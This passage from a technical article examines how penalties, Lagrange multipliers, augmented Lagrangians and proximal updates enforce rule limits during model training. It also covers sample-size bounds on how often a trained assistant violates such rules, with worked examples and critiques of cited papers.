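With a fixed weight of 2.5, the one-parameter example gives θ = −0.25, far below the limit, because the penalty keeps rewarding lower values of θ after the model complies. Suppose the penalty is clipped at zero instead:

(θ − 1)² + β max(0, θ − 0.5).

Now lowering θ below 0.5 earns no reward. A weight of 0.8 is too small and gives θ = 0.6, but every weight of 1 or more gives exactly θ = 0.5. Mathematicians call this an exact penalty, because the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one.

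The weight has to be larger than the most that the task loss can improve per unit of violation. With θ* as the best compliant model, this means

β > [ f(θ*) − f(θ) ] / [ g(θ) − c ]

for every θ that exceeds the limit. In a convex problem, where both curves bend only upwards, this threshold normally equals the right multiplier. The trouble is that working it out requires the solution θ*, so in practice developers guess a large number. Squaring the clipped violation, as many developers do, loses the exactness, because a squared penalty is nearly flat just above the limit.

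Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the threshold can be well above the multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, but they prove that no fixed weight on sin x gives this solution. Weights below 1, including the correct multiplier of 0.58, give x = π/2, which violates the limit. Weights above 1 give x = 0, which is far stricter than necessary.

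Clipping changes this result, because the condition above puts the minimum of the loss at π/6 for any fixed weight over 1.73 on max(0, sin x − 0.5). That threshold is three times the multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exclude penalties on the violation itself from their criticism, so their proof is an argument against unclipped penalties. An adjustable multiplier did not solve the example with plain updates, which either oscillated or got stuck at one end of the range in their tests. They had to damp the movement of the multiplier, which has the same effect as adding a quadratic term to the loss.

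In the same example, a mixture that picks x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half has an average sin x of 0.5, which is within the limit. Its average loss is 0.5, lower than the 0.87 of the best single compliant model, and the difference is an example of the duality gap. But the mixture violates the limit half the time, because sin x is 1 when x = π/2.

Very large weights make training difficult. The one-parameter example shows this with the clipped penalty, β = 1,000 and a learning rate of 0.001. Each training step moves θ by the learning rate times the slope. A model at θ = 0.51 is barely over the limit, but the slope there is about 999, so one step moves it to −0.49. The slope below the limit is gentle, so the model needs around 550 steps to return. Karalias and Loukas mention the temptation to let β go to infinity, but they tuned the balance on a validation set because this made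 training in small batches work better.

A multiplier can also act on a clipped violation, one of two options that Fioretto and colleagues list. At a step size of 5, λ then jumps from 0 to 2.5 in one update, θ lands on 0.5, and both stay there because the violation is now zero. Without clipping, the same step size caused an endless cycle. *Constrained Deep Networks* (Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues, 2019) points out the drawback that such a multiplier can never decrease. When training estimates the violation from small batches, a compliant model sometimes appears to be over the limit by chance, and each such error permanently raises the multiplier.

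### The evidence for adjustable weights

Ramirez and colleagues base much of their case on how hard it is to find a good fixed weight. In one test, they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits using at most half of its connections. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of the connections active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. They needed seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of the target by repeatedly halving the range of weights. But overshooting the target did little harm, since the network with 25.3% of its connections active still classified 99.97% of its training images correctly.

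Another test made overshooting expensive. They trained a simple classifier on 400 points, half from each of two classes, and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as step sizes for a multiplier and as fixed weights:

| Value tried | Average probability with a multiplier | Average probability with a fixed weight | Accuracy with a fixed weight |
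|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 59.6% | 50.0% | 99.8% |
| 0.00215 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 54.2% | 99.5% |
| 2.15 | 70.0% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| 4.6 | 70.0% | 88.9% | 50.3% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 99.5% | 50.0% |

When the 20 values were used as step sizes, 15 reached the target, with an accuracy of 84%. The other five were so small that the multiplier did not grow enough before training ended. When the values were used as fixed weights, none reached the target. Every value except 2.15 either left the probability close to 50% or pushed it towards 100%.

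This is good evidence that step sizes are easier to choose than unclipped weights. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a working weight between 1 and 2.15, and the multiplier settled in that range, at 1.83. They did not try a clipped penalty, which would have no further effect once the model reached 70%. With clipping, several of the larger weights might have worked too. The test measured the constraint only on the training points, so it shows how reliably a developer can reach a limit in training, but not what V would be on new inputs.

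Multipliers did less well in earlier work with larger networks. Kervadec and colleagues reported in 2019 that simple squared penalties had outperformed Lagrangian methods at image segmentation and human pose estimation. They attributed this to instability from alternating between noisy training steps and multiplier updates. In the pose work, each step also enforced only a random subset of the constraints, so a later step could undo the progress of an earlier one.

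They also criticize clipped penalties, which have no effect on a rule while the model is keeping it. Training the model to stop breaking one rule can therefore make it break another, and correcting that can make it break the first again. They propose a barrier instead, a loss term that starts to rise before the model reaches the limit. In their image tests, the barrier did better than penalties and earlier Lagrangian methods on accuracy, compliance and stability.

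### The case for a large fixed weight

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for the opposite choice when training language models. They start from Safe RLHF, which uses a multiplier to limit average harm, and replace the multiplier with a fixed weight on a clipped violation. One learned model scores each response for helpfulness, r, and another, the cost model, gives it a harm score c between 0 and 1. Training maximises

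E[r] − β max(0, E[c] − d),

where d is the limit on average harm.

The theorem assumes that rewards stay between −R and R. If β is at least R/ε, the model that maximises this objective has an average harm score of at most d + ε, and its average reward is at least that of the best model within the limit. For R = 10 and ε = 0.01, β must be at least 1,000. The reasoning is similar to the L/β argument. A model that exceeded the limit by more than ε would have a penalty larger than R, making its total negative, so a compliant model would have a higher total.

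The last step assumes that the best compliant model has a reward of at least zero, which the stated conditions do not ensure. If every compliant model has a reward of −R, a model that exceeds the limit by 1.5ε and has a reward of R still scores higher, with a total of −0.5R after the penalty. Doubling the weight to 2R/ε fixes the proof.

Even the repaired theorem falls well short of bounding V. It applies to the exact maximiser, which training may not find, and it limits only an average score. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the objective enforces safety on average, not for each response. Because the clipping applies to the average, safe responses can still offset unsafe ones. If a response counts as unsafe when its score is at least 0.5, an average score of 0.01 limits the unsafe share to 2%, whereas an average of 0.5 allows every response to be unsafe. Both figures depend on the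 cost model scoring responses accurately.

In practice, Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate weight by experiment, without working out R. When they fixed it at 30, all responses in their test were safe according to the cost model, but many became much less helpful. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) stayed unsafe. This comparison can't separate the effect of fixing the weight from the effect of making it at least three times larger. If rewards ran up to 10, a weight of 30 would give ε = 0.33 under the original theorem, a wide margin on a scale from 0 to 1.

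The most informative experiment varied the cost model and the training objective separately, with people judging the responses:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed weight, clipped | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed weight, clipped | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Switching to the fixed weight raised the share of safe responses by 6.3 percentage points with the old cost model and by 18.3 with the new one. Switching the cost model raised it by 11.3 points under the multiplier and by 23.3 under the fixed weight, so the cost model had the larger effect. The fixed weight did better in this test, but Pandit and colleagues report no sample size or variation between runs for it. The switch to a fixed weight also introduced clipping, and testing a multiplier on the same clipped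 violation would show which of the two changes produced the gain.

The new cost model was trained on 2,500 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The old one was also trained on comparisons between pairs of responses. Pandit and colleagues argue that these can outweigh the labels, since K responses have K labels but K(K − 1)/2 possible pairs. A safe response can then get an unsafe score because it lost many comparisons to safer ones. When they trained their cost model on Safe RLHF's own data, it wrongly flagged 22 of 466 safe test responses, while the old one flagged 422. However, it missed 8 of 534 unsafe responses, and the old one missed none.

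On 120 new jailbreak prompts, the full method gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22, but these counts came from the new cost model, which was also used to train the method. Human comparisons on 1,172 prompts showed a smaller advantage. People preferred the method's response for harmlessness 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, with 40 ties. In a separate check of 1,000 of the method's responses, the cost model classified 898 as safe, but people judged 56 of those unsafe.

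Pandit and colleagues also use the penalty after training. The language model writes ten candidate responses to a prompt, and a program picks the one with the highest value of r − β max(0, c − d). The clipping applies to each response, so safe responses cannot offset unsafe ones. With only ten candidates, the program can find the best one exactly. If at least one candidate is within the limit and β is large enough, the chosen response has a harm score of at most d + ε. People judged 76 of 80 responses chosen this way to be safe, compared with 49 of 80 when the candidates came from Safe RLHF. The program could instead discard every candidate over the limit, which would remove the ε and the need to choose a weight.

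## Proximal and augmented Lagrangian updates

With a penalty weight of 1,000, a single training step took the one-parameter model from 0.51, just over its limit of 0.5, to −0.49. A proximal update avoids this kind of overshoot. From the current parameters θₖ, it moves to

θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimises F(θ) + ‖θ − θₖ‖² / (2γ),

where F is the training objective, ‖θ − θₖ‖ is the distance moved, and a smaller γ makes moving more expensive. With γ equal to the learning rate in that example, 0.001, the update lands exactly on 0.5. An ordinary step uses only the slope at the starting point, which is very steep. The proximal update takes the whole objective into account, including the place where the penalty stops. The drawback is that every update is a minimisation problem of its own.

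Researchers use "proximal" for three techniques with different guarantees: penalizing changes to the multiplier, penalizing changes to the model's parameters, and limiting how far a policy or a learned rule can move. Penalizing changes to the multiplier leads to the augmented Lagrangian, which can find models that no choice of multiplier alone would produce.

### A compliant model that no multiplier selects

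Suppose the shop has three candidate assistants and a limit of 3% on V. With a multiplier λ, training picks the assistant with the lowest task loss + λ(V − 0.03).

| Assistant | Task loss | V | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 2.5 | Total at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 8% | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.300 |
| B | 0.30 | 0% | 0.270 | 0.225 | 0.180 |
| C | 0.27 | 2% | 0.260 | 0.245 | 0.230 |

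C is the best assistant within the limit, but it never has the lowest total. Its total is lower than B's only when λ is below 1.5, and lower than A's only when λ is above 2.83. Training therefore produces A for any λ below 2.5 and B for any λ above 2.5.

The lowest total in each column is a lower bound on the loss of any compliant assistant, and the highest such bound for any λ is 0.225. C's loss is 0.27, so the duality gap is 0.045. A mixture that sends three requests in eight to A and the rest to B has a V of exactly 3% and a loss of 0.225, so a shop that can run both assistants would do better with the mixture than with C. The gap matters if the shop wants to deploy a single model, or doesn't want three customers in eight to get an assistant that breaks the rule 8% of the time.

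A quadratic penalty, (ρ/2)(excess)², can replace the multiplier, where the excess is the amount by which V is over the limit. The penalty is zero for B and C. A has an excess of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.00125ρ, so C has the lowest total once 0.10 + 0.00125ρ is more than 0.27, which means ρ > 136. A linear penalty clipped at zero also selects C, for any weight above 3.4. The threshold for ρ depends heavily on how close A is to the limit. If A had a V of 3.1%, ρ would have to exceed 340,000.

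When parameters vary continuously, a quadratic penalty alone leaves the model slightly over the limit. In the one-parameter problem, for example, ρ = 136 gives θ = 0.507. The augmented Lagrangian therefore keeps the multiplier alongside the quadratic penalty.

### A charge on moving the multiplier

Write u for the excess g(θ) − c, which can now be negative. For any given model, choose a new multiplier λ′ ≥ 0 that makes the excess as costly as possible, minus a charge for moving away from the current λ:

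maximise λ′u − (λ′ − λ)² / (2ρ).

The answer is λ′ = max(0, λ + ρu). Putting it back into the expression and adding the task loss gives

f(θ) + [ max(0, λ + ρu)² − λ² ] / (2ρ),

which is the augmented Lagrangian. While λ + ρu is positive, the added part equals λu + (ρ/2)u², a multiplier term plus a quadratic charge. Once the model is far enough below the limit, the added part is constant, so there is no reward for going further.

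R. Tyrrell Rockafellar helped develop both augmented Lagrangians and proximal methods in the 1970s. In a convex problem, minimising over the model and maximising over the multiplier can normally be done in either order, so training with the augmented Lagrangian amounts to a series of proximal updates on the multiplier. In a non-convex problem the order matters, and convergence needs a separate proof.

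The classic procedure alternates between minimising this objective over θ and replacing λ with max(0, λ + ρu). On the one-parameter problem with ρ = 5, successive iterations give θ = 0.643, 0.541 and 0.512 and λ = 0.714, 0.918 and 0.977, approaching the solution θ = 0.5 and λ = 1. Plain dual ascent with a step size of 5 cycled on the same problem without converging.

### Which solutions training can reach

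*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) explains why plain multiplier updates miss some solutions. For example, minimising cos x with sin x at or below 0.5 has a solution at x = π/6, where the correct multiplier is 0.58 and the Lagrangian has a curvature of −1.15. The solution is therefore a local maximum of the Lagrangian in x, so gradient descent steps move away from it. The augmented Lagrangian's quadratic term adds 0.75ρ to the curvature, which makes the solution a local minimum once ρ is above 1.54.

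The general theorem is local. If training starts close enough to a solution, ρ is large enough and the step sizes are small enough, then alternating gradient steps on the model and the multiplier converge to it, with the error eventually shrinking by a roughly constant factor per step. The solution must satisfy three conditions:

- The slopes of the constraints that are exactly at their limits are linearly independent.
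- Each of those constraints has a positive multiplier.
- The Lagrangian curves upwards in every direction that keeps those constraints at their limits.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien also prove that every stable resting point of the procedure is a local solution of the constrained problem. But a much better compliant model may still exist elsewhere, and working out how large ρ has to be requires knowing the solution. A very large ρ removes the oscillations but slows training, because it makes the objective much steeper in some directions than in others.

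The paper's main result concerns a popular alternative, which adjusts the multiplier according to both the size of the violation and its change. If the violation is falling, the multiplier rises less. For constraints that require an exact value, this method produces the same sequence of models as gradient steps on the augmented Lagrangian, given matching settings and starting points. For upper limits, the two methods have the same stable end points. That explains why damping the multiplier solved the cosine problem in the earlier experiments by Ramirez and colleagues. The equivalence fails if training takes several model steps between multiplier updates, because the later steps minimise the plain Lagrangian.

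Developers usually raise ρ during training. Hu, Basir and Senocak (2025), in *Conditionally adaptive augmented Lagrangian method for physics-informed learning*, train networks to satisfy physical equations. They describe a textbook schedule that doubles ρ at every update until it reaches a cap of 10,000 after 14 updates, and warn that such growth can upset the balance between the objective and the constraints. A more cautious schedule doubles ρ only when the violation has failed to shrink. Their method gives each constraint a separate ρ that never falls, and updates the multipliers only when the current objective has nearly stopped improving.

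### Strong duality for learning problems

In *AL-COLE*, Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025) apply the augmented Lagrangian to learning problems and prove strong duality, meaning the duality gap is zero. Let p(r) be the lowest task loss available when the limit is relaxed by r. For the three assistants, p(0) is 0.27 and p(0.05) is 0.10. A multiplier closes the gap only if some straight line through p(0) stays at or below p everywhere, and the drop to 0.10 makes that impossible here. The quadratic penalty replaces the line with a parabola, 0.27 − (ρ/2)r², which bends below the drop if ρ is large enough. The parabola fails only if the loss falls suddenly at an arbitrarily small relaxation of the limit.

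Boero and colleagues exclude sudden drops with four assumptions:

- The task loss cannot fall below some fixed value, which is true of most losses for classification.
- The set of allowed parameters includes its own boundary.
- The model's outputs change continuously with its parameters, and the losses are continuous in the outputs and bounded across labels. The violation indicator jumps, so the constraint has to use a smoother violation term.
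- For some relaxed limit and some loss level above the optimum, the models that meet both form a compact set. In particular, their parameters cannot run off to infinity.

These assumptions give a zero gap, but training might approach the best multiplier and quadratic weight without ever reaching them. To show that finite values exist, the paper adds three more assumptions. The active constraints, meaning those exactly at their limits, must have linearly independent gradients. The losses and the network must be twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU units because they have a kink at zero. Finally, the Lagrangian must curve upwards at the solution in the directions that the active constraints allow.

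Boero and colleagues call the independence and curvature assumptions less transparent than the others but note that researchers typically assume them. Ordinary networks can easily violate them. Many classifiers turn scores into probabilities with softmax, which gives the same result if every score rises by the same amount. Raising all the output biases equally therefore doesn't change the predictions, so the set of good models is unbounded and the curvature in that direction is zero. This violates the compactness and curvature assumptions. Restricting the parameters to a fixed range restores compactness, and fixing one score at zero removes this flat direction, but large networks usually have others. The gap may still close when the assumptions fail, because they are sufficient but not necessary.

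The convergence theorem addresses a problem with plain multipliers, whose guarantees often cover an average or a mixture of models. With the augmented Lagrangian, the models themselves approach compliance, and if the multipliers stay bounded, their task loss approaches the best compliant value. A developer can then deploy the last model. The theorem requires the multipliers and the quadratic weight to approach the best dual value, with some margin to spare in the weight. It also requires each model to come ever closer to the global minimum of the current objective. For a neural network, nobody can check this. (A further theorem in the paper extends the guarantee from the training data to the underlying distribution, under an assumption of uniform convergence.)

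### Checking the multiplier update

The update printed in *AL-CoLe* doesn't match the objective it is supposed to serve. The paper writes ℓ for the excess and α for the quadratic weight, and adds αΨ(ℓ, λ/α) to the loss, where

Ψ(x, y) = [ max(0, 2x + y)² − y² ] / 4.

While 2ℓ + λ/α is positive, the added term equals λℓ + αℓ², so α corresponds to ρ/2. Its slope with respect to ℓ is max(0, λ + 2αℓ), which is the price of a little more violation for the current model. The standard method adopts that price as the next multiplier:

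- If ℓ ≥ −λ/(2α), the new λ is λ + 2αℓ.
- Otherwise, the new λ is 0.

The paper prints λ + ℓ/α for the upper case and λ − 2λ/α for the lower. With λ = α = 1 and ℓ = −0.5, which is on the boundary, both derived formulas give 0, but the printed ones give 0.5 and −1. A negative multiplier would reward violations. The printed formulas agree with each other on the boundary only if α = 1/4. Under the printed update, a given violation also changes λ less as α grows. With α = 10, λ = 1 and an excess of 0.02, the derived update raises λ to 1.4 and the printed one to 1.002.

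This may be a misprint. It does not affect the convergence theorem, which holds for any sequence of multipliers that approaches the best dual value. A developer should use the derived version, but it is unclear which version the experiments used.

### The COMPAS experiment

Boero and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. The constraints limited how much the predicted probabilities changed, on average, when only a protected attribute such as gender or race was altered. The researchers trained one classifier without constraints, one with the plain Lagrangian and one with the augmented Lagrangian, using the same settings for the last two.

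The multipliers moved more smoothly under the augmented Lagrangian, and the constraints oscillated less, especially those that were hard to satisfy. Boero and colleagues report that the share of predictions that change when gender is flipped fell from 7.6% to 1.5%. The 7.6% is probably for the plain Lagrangian, because the preceding sentence in their paper compares the last models from the two constrained methods. But it could be for the unconstrained classifier, which also appears in the accompanying figure.

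A mixture of models from different stages of the plain Lagrangian's training was about as accurate and fair as the augmented Lagrangian's last model. The plain method had evidently found good models, but stopping at the last one was unreliable. The main advantage of the augmented Lagrangian here is that the developer can store and run one model instead of several. The constraint limited an average change in probabilities, so the theorem does not guarantee the 1.5%, which is a test result. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) also reports better results with the augmented version when fine-tuning language models.

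### A charge on moving the parameters

Proximal updates on the model's parameters rely on weak convexity to split non-convex training into easier, convex problems. A function F is κ-weakly convex if F(θ) + (κ/2)‖θ‖² is convex, so its curvature is never below −κ. The cosine is weakly convex with κ = 1. Functions with a downward kink aren't weakly convex for any κ, and networks with ReLU units often have such kinks. For example, the slope of (1 − max(0, w))² drops from 0 to −2 at w = 0.

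If F is κ-weakly convex, a quadratic charge with a weight above κ cancels the downward curvature. *Quadratically Regularized Subgradient Methods for Weakly Convex Optimization with Weakly Convex Constraints* (2019) puts the charge into both the objective and the constraint. From the current θₖ, each step solves

minimise f(θ) + (κ′/2)‖θ − θₖ‖², subject to u(θ) + (κ′/2)‖θ − θₖ‖² ≤ 0,

where κ′ is larger than κ. The charge can only make the constraint stricter, so if the current model is compliant, an exact solution of the step is compliant too.

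On the cosine problem with κ′ = 2, the method starts at x = 0.1 and moves to 0.20, 0.39, 0.51 and 0.523, approaching the solution at 0.5236 without breaking the limit. If it starts at exactly x = 0, it stays there because the cosine is flat at that point. This is the worst compliant point in the range, since cos x is highest there.

Such a stop is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only near-stationarity, in the form of a nearly ε-KKT (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) point. This is a point close to one that meets three conditions: the slopes of the objective and the constraints, weighted by multipliers, cancel to within ε; no constraint exceeds its limit by more than ε; and constraints with room to spare have a multiplier of zero. All three hold exactly at x = 0. The guarantee usually requires a Slater condition, which means that there is some way to satisfy the constraints with room to spare.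 *First-Order Methods for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functional Constrained Optimization* (2022) also covers problems without this condition, but there the guarantee weakens to Fritz John points, where the objective can have a weight of zero, so the guarantee may have no bearing on how good the model is at its task.

When the solver for each step works from samples, its result is random, so the 2019 method requires the solver to come close enough to the answer with probability at least 1 − δ. This δ bounds the probability that the solver fails, so it is not the δ in a confidence level for V.

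### How many steps it takes

*Local convergence of an inexact proximal algorithm for weakly convex functions* (2023) reports that, without constraints, proximal updates on a weakly convex function need on the order of ε⁻² steps if each can be computed exactly. *Damped Proximal Augmented Lagrangian Method for weakly-Convex Problems with Convex Constraints* (2023) gives a method for weakly convex objectives with convex constraints that also needs on the order of ε⁻² rounds, each containing a minimisation.

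The rates are much worse when the constraints are themselves only weakly convex and can be measured only on random samples. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) compare the known methods in *Single-loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints*. Proximal methods like those just described need on the order of ε⁻⁶ steps, counting the inner loop that solves each subproblem, so making ε ten times smaller multiplies the bound by a million. An earlier single-loop method needed on the order of ε⁻⁸ steps, even with a convex constraint.

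Yang and colleagues reach ε⁻⁶ with a single loop by returning to the clipped linear penalty. They don't compute proximal updates during training, but use them in the proof to show that a nearby point is almost stationary. Their penalty works with a constant weight β, provided that

β > (ε + L) / s,

where L is the steepest slope of the task loss and s is the smallest slope of the total clipped violation at any model that breaks a constraint. With a squared penalty, the weight has to grow like 1/ε, which by their analysis would lead to ε⁻¹² when the functions have kinks.

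The critical assumption is that s is positive, which means training can always move back toward compliance. Yang and colleagues argue that gradient-based methods generally cannot solve the problem without such a condition. The cosine example violates this assumption because sin x is flat at π/2, where it is far over the limit, so the gradient gives a model that starts there no direction back. They suggest a weaker version in which training starts from a compliant model and takes steps small enough to stay near the limit. This weaker condition holds in the example because the slope is at least 0.8 when sin x is between 0.5 and 0.6. In their experiments, they found that a condition implying a positive s held along the path training took.

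Even reaching a small positive s can take many training steps. The theorem's bound on the number of steps grows with β⁶, so halving s roughly doubles the required β and multiplies the bound by 64. The theorem also applies to a model drawn at random from all the training steps, not to the last one. The drawn model meets the conditions on the constraints with a probability that approaches 1 as ε shrinks. *Prox-PEP* (2026) combines proximal steps with an exact penalty, and its definition of an approximate solution again allows each constraint to exceed its limit by ε.

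### Limits on how far a policy or a rule can move

In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions, "proximal" usually refers to a limit on changes in the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the model chooses each action. The widely used method proximal policy optimisation (PPO) discourages large changes to those probabilities in any one update. This helps keep training stable, but the limit is relative to the previous policy and does not depend on any rule. If the assistant skips approval half the time and each update can reduce that probability by at most a fifth of its current value, it needs at least 18 updates to get below 1%. The same limit would also slow any increase in how often the assistant breaks the rule.

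Limits on movement have a different purpose when the rule itself is learned. *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to read pictures of Sudoku puzzles while a second procedure works out the rules. The training data contain the pictures and the solutions, but no labels for the pictured digits. Each learned rule requires a specific number of yes/no statements in a set to be true. For example, exactly one of the nine statements "this cell is a 5", one for each cell in the top row, must be true.

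Many of the candidate rules would otherwise become copies of the same one, so Li and colleagues add a penalty λ‖w − w⁽⁰⁾‖² for moving a rule's weights w away from their random starting point w⁽⁰⁾. They call this penalty a trust region, and its λ is a fixed coefficient, not a Lagrange multiplier. They also use proximal updates, which penalize distance from the current w instead. These updates handle poorly scaled data that would slow ordinary gradient steps, and each has an exact formula because the loss for learning rules is quadratic.

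The paper's first theorem about this method shows that the expected squared gradients of the network's loss and the rules' loss both shrink in proportion to 1/√K after K steps, so making them ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many steps. The result holds for smooth losses, unbiased gradient estimates with limited variance, suitable step sizes, and a steadily rising or falling weight on the network's own reading of the digits. The second theorem bounds the probability that two rules with random starting points end up as the same given rule. The bound is a product with one squared factor per statement, so 20 statements with factors of 0.9 give a bound of 0.9^40, or about 1.5%.

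That bound can easily become uninformative. Each factor is a quantity divided by 2λ, capped at 1. Li and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so a factor stops tightening the bound once the quantity reaches 0.2. The quantity includes a weight that pushes the rules towards whole numbers, and this weight increases during training.

The experimental evidence for the trust region is stronger. On one set of puzzles, the full method read and solved 95.5% correctly, compared with 0% when Li and colleagues removed the trust region. On a harder set, the figures were 93.1% and 3.9%. The full method also recovered all 324 rules of Sudoku exactly. Results were worse on a driving task, where the system had to detect obstacles in camera images and plan a route around them. Its paths hit an obstacle 32.8% of the time on one dataset and 57.8% on another. Even a reference system trained with labelled obstacles had collision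 rates of 28.3% and 52.9%. Neither theorem limits these rates, because a small gradient does not imply that the network detects the obstacles or that the learned rules are right.

### The data behind the constraint

Yang and colleagues assume that each batch gives an unbiased estimate of the constraint. If every batch consisted of new requests from D, their result would apply to the true mean of the violation term. But at ε = 0.1 the bound is a million steps, ignoring constant factors, so a shop with 10,000 requests would have to reuse each one many times. The theorem then applies to the mean over those 10,000 requests, as does the convergence theorem of *AL-CoLe*. The assistant that memorised its training requests would therefore satisfy the constraint in both theorems.

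## What training data alone can guarantee

A bound on V that uses only the training data has to rule out cases like the assistant that memorised its training requests. This requires limiting the set of models that training could have produced.

### The basic bound

Let V̂ be the share of the N training examples on which a model breaks the rule. If the shop had fixed the model before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality would give, with confidence 1 − δ,

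V ≤ V̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) ).

For 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. (This is wider than the 0.8 points given earlier because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every N, not only for large N.)

Training chooses the model after seeing the data, so the margin must hold for every model it could have chosen. If there are K such models, allowing each one a failure probability of δ/K keeps the total at δ and replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(K/δ). A million candidates widen the margin only from 1.2 to 2.9 points, because the margin depends on the logarithm of K.

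Counting fails for a class with infinitely many models, such as all the settings of a neural network's weights. The usual substitute is uniform convergence. Suppose that, with confidence 1 − δ, V and V̂ differ by at most ζ for all models in the class at once. Then the trained model satisfies

V ≤ V̂ + ζ.

The bound does not include the multiplier or the proximal step. They affect whether training reaches a low V̂ and a good task loss, but two developers who reach the same V̂ within the same class get the same bound, even if one used a multiplier and the other a fixed penalty.

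The memorising assistant shows how strong a requirement uniform convergence is. If, for every possible training set, the class contains a model that follows the rule on that set and breaks it elsewhere, then there is always a model with a V̂ of zero and a V near 100%, so ζ must be close to 1 and the bound is useless.

Uniform convergence also has to hold for the violation indicator. If it holds only for the violation term ℓ, the developer has to divide the bound on the mean of ℓ by the floor t to bound V, as before. With a floor of 0.5, a training mean of 0.005 and a ζ of 0.005, V is at most 2%.

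### Learnability with constraints

The standard theory of learning from samples calls a class probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if, for any ε and δ, enough examples let some procedure find a model whose loss is within ε of the best in the class, with confidence 1 − δ and whatever the distribution. Chamon and Ribeiro extend this definition to constraints and call it PACC, with the extra C for "constrained". With confidence 1 − δ, the procedure must return a model for which:

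- The mean task loss is at most ε above that of the best compliant model.
- Each average constraint exceeds its limit by at most ε.
- Each pointwise constraint holds except on a set of inputs with probability at most ε.

For a pointwise rule, the last condition is V ≤ ε.

Their theorem is that, for bounded losses, a class is PACC learnable exactly when it is PAC learnable. The procedure is to minimise the task loss on the training examples among models that satisfy the constraints on those examples. A sufficient number of examples is

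N ≥ C (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where C is an unspecified constant and d is the class's VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. This is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes/no answers. For example, the class of policies "pay any refund below some threshold" has d = 1. It can pay or decline any single amount, but no threshold pays $80 and declines $50.

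The proof for the violation rate is the basic bound with V̂ = 0. The proof for the task loss has a gap because it assumes that near-optimality follows immediately. This is true for pointwise constraints, since a model that complies on every input also complies on every training example. Under an average constraint, however, the best compliant model may sit exactly at the limit, and then its measured violation rate will exceed the limit in about half of all samples. Suppose assistant C from the earlier example had a V of exactly 3%, the shop's limit. However large the sample, training would reject C, with its loss of 0.27, about half the time and choose B, with a loss of 0.30. Loosening the limit by ζ during training fixes the problem, but the true excess can then reach 2ζ.

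The proof also applies the VC bound to any bounded function of the model's output. This is valid for yes/no outputs but not for numerical ones. Suppose each model outputs one fixed number θ, and the rule depends on the sign of sin(θy), where y is a number in the data. Even this one-parameter class can produce every pattern of violations on suitably chosen sets of examples of any size. The d in the formula should therefore be the VC dimension of the violation patterns.

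### How many examples the bound needs

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 10 million examples at d = 1,000 and 10 billion at d = 1,000,000, before multiplying by C. Chamon and Ribeiro's appendix has a version with no unspecified constant. With k constraints,

ζ(N) = √( [1 + ln( 4(k + 2)(2N)^d / δ )] / N ).

This needs about 20 to 30 times as many examples. For a shop with 10,000 requests, one rule and d = 1,000, it limits V to at most 99.5%.

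Some of this cost is avoidable if the model breaks the rule on no training example. The 1/ε² comes from having to estimate a violation rate that could be anything. To show that a model with no observed violations has a V of at most ε, a standard result in learning theory requires only

2 (2eN/d)^d · 2^(−εN/2) ≤ δ,

where e is 2.718. The required N then grows roughly like 1/ε. The table compares the three formulas for V ≤ 1% at 95% confidence:

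| d | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² | Explicit ζ(N) | No training violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 130,000 | 1.6 million | 29,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 198 million | 2.8 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10 billion | 270 billion | 2.8 billion |

For ReLU networks, d is at least roughly proportional to the number of weights and grows with the number of layers. A network with a million weights, which is small by current standards, therefore belongs in the last row at best. Large networks can also fit training sets with random labels, so no useful ζ can hold for every network of that size.

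The bound covers the worst model in the class under the worst distribution, so even when d is large, the trained network may break the rule far less often than the bound allows. But the shop cannot show this from V̂ and the size of the network.

Other measures of the class can be smaller than d. Boero and colleagues, in *Everywhere Learning*, derive ζ from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models' losses can match random signs on a sample of size N. For the violation indicator, the formula is

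ζ = 2R + √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ),

where R is the complexity. R depends on the actual distribution of inputs, so it can be low for an easy one. If the class can produce every pattern of violations on the sample, however, R is 1/2 and ζ is more than 1.

### Counting only what training changed

The bound for K models gave each of them an equal share of δ, but the shares can differ. Suppose the shop fixes a code for describing models before it sees the data, and gives a model with a b-bit description a share of δ/2^b. (No description may be the beginning of another, so that the shares add up to at most δ.) A model with no training violations then satisfies

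V ≤ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N.

This is a compression bound. With 10,000 examples, guaranteeing V ≤ 1% requires a description of at most about 140 bits. With a million examples, the description can be up to about 14,400 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes.

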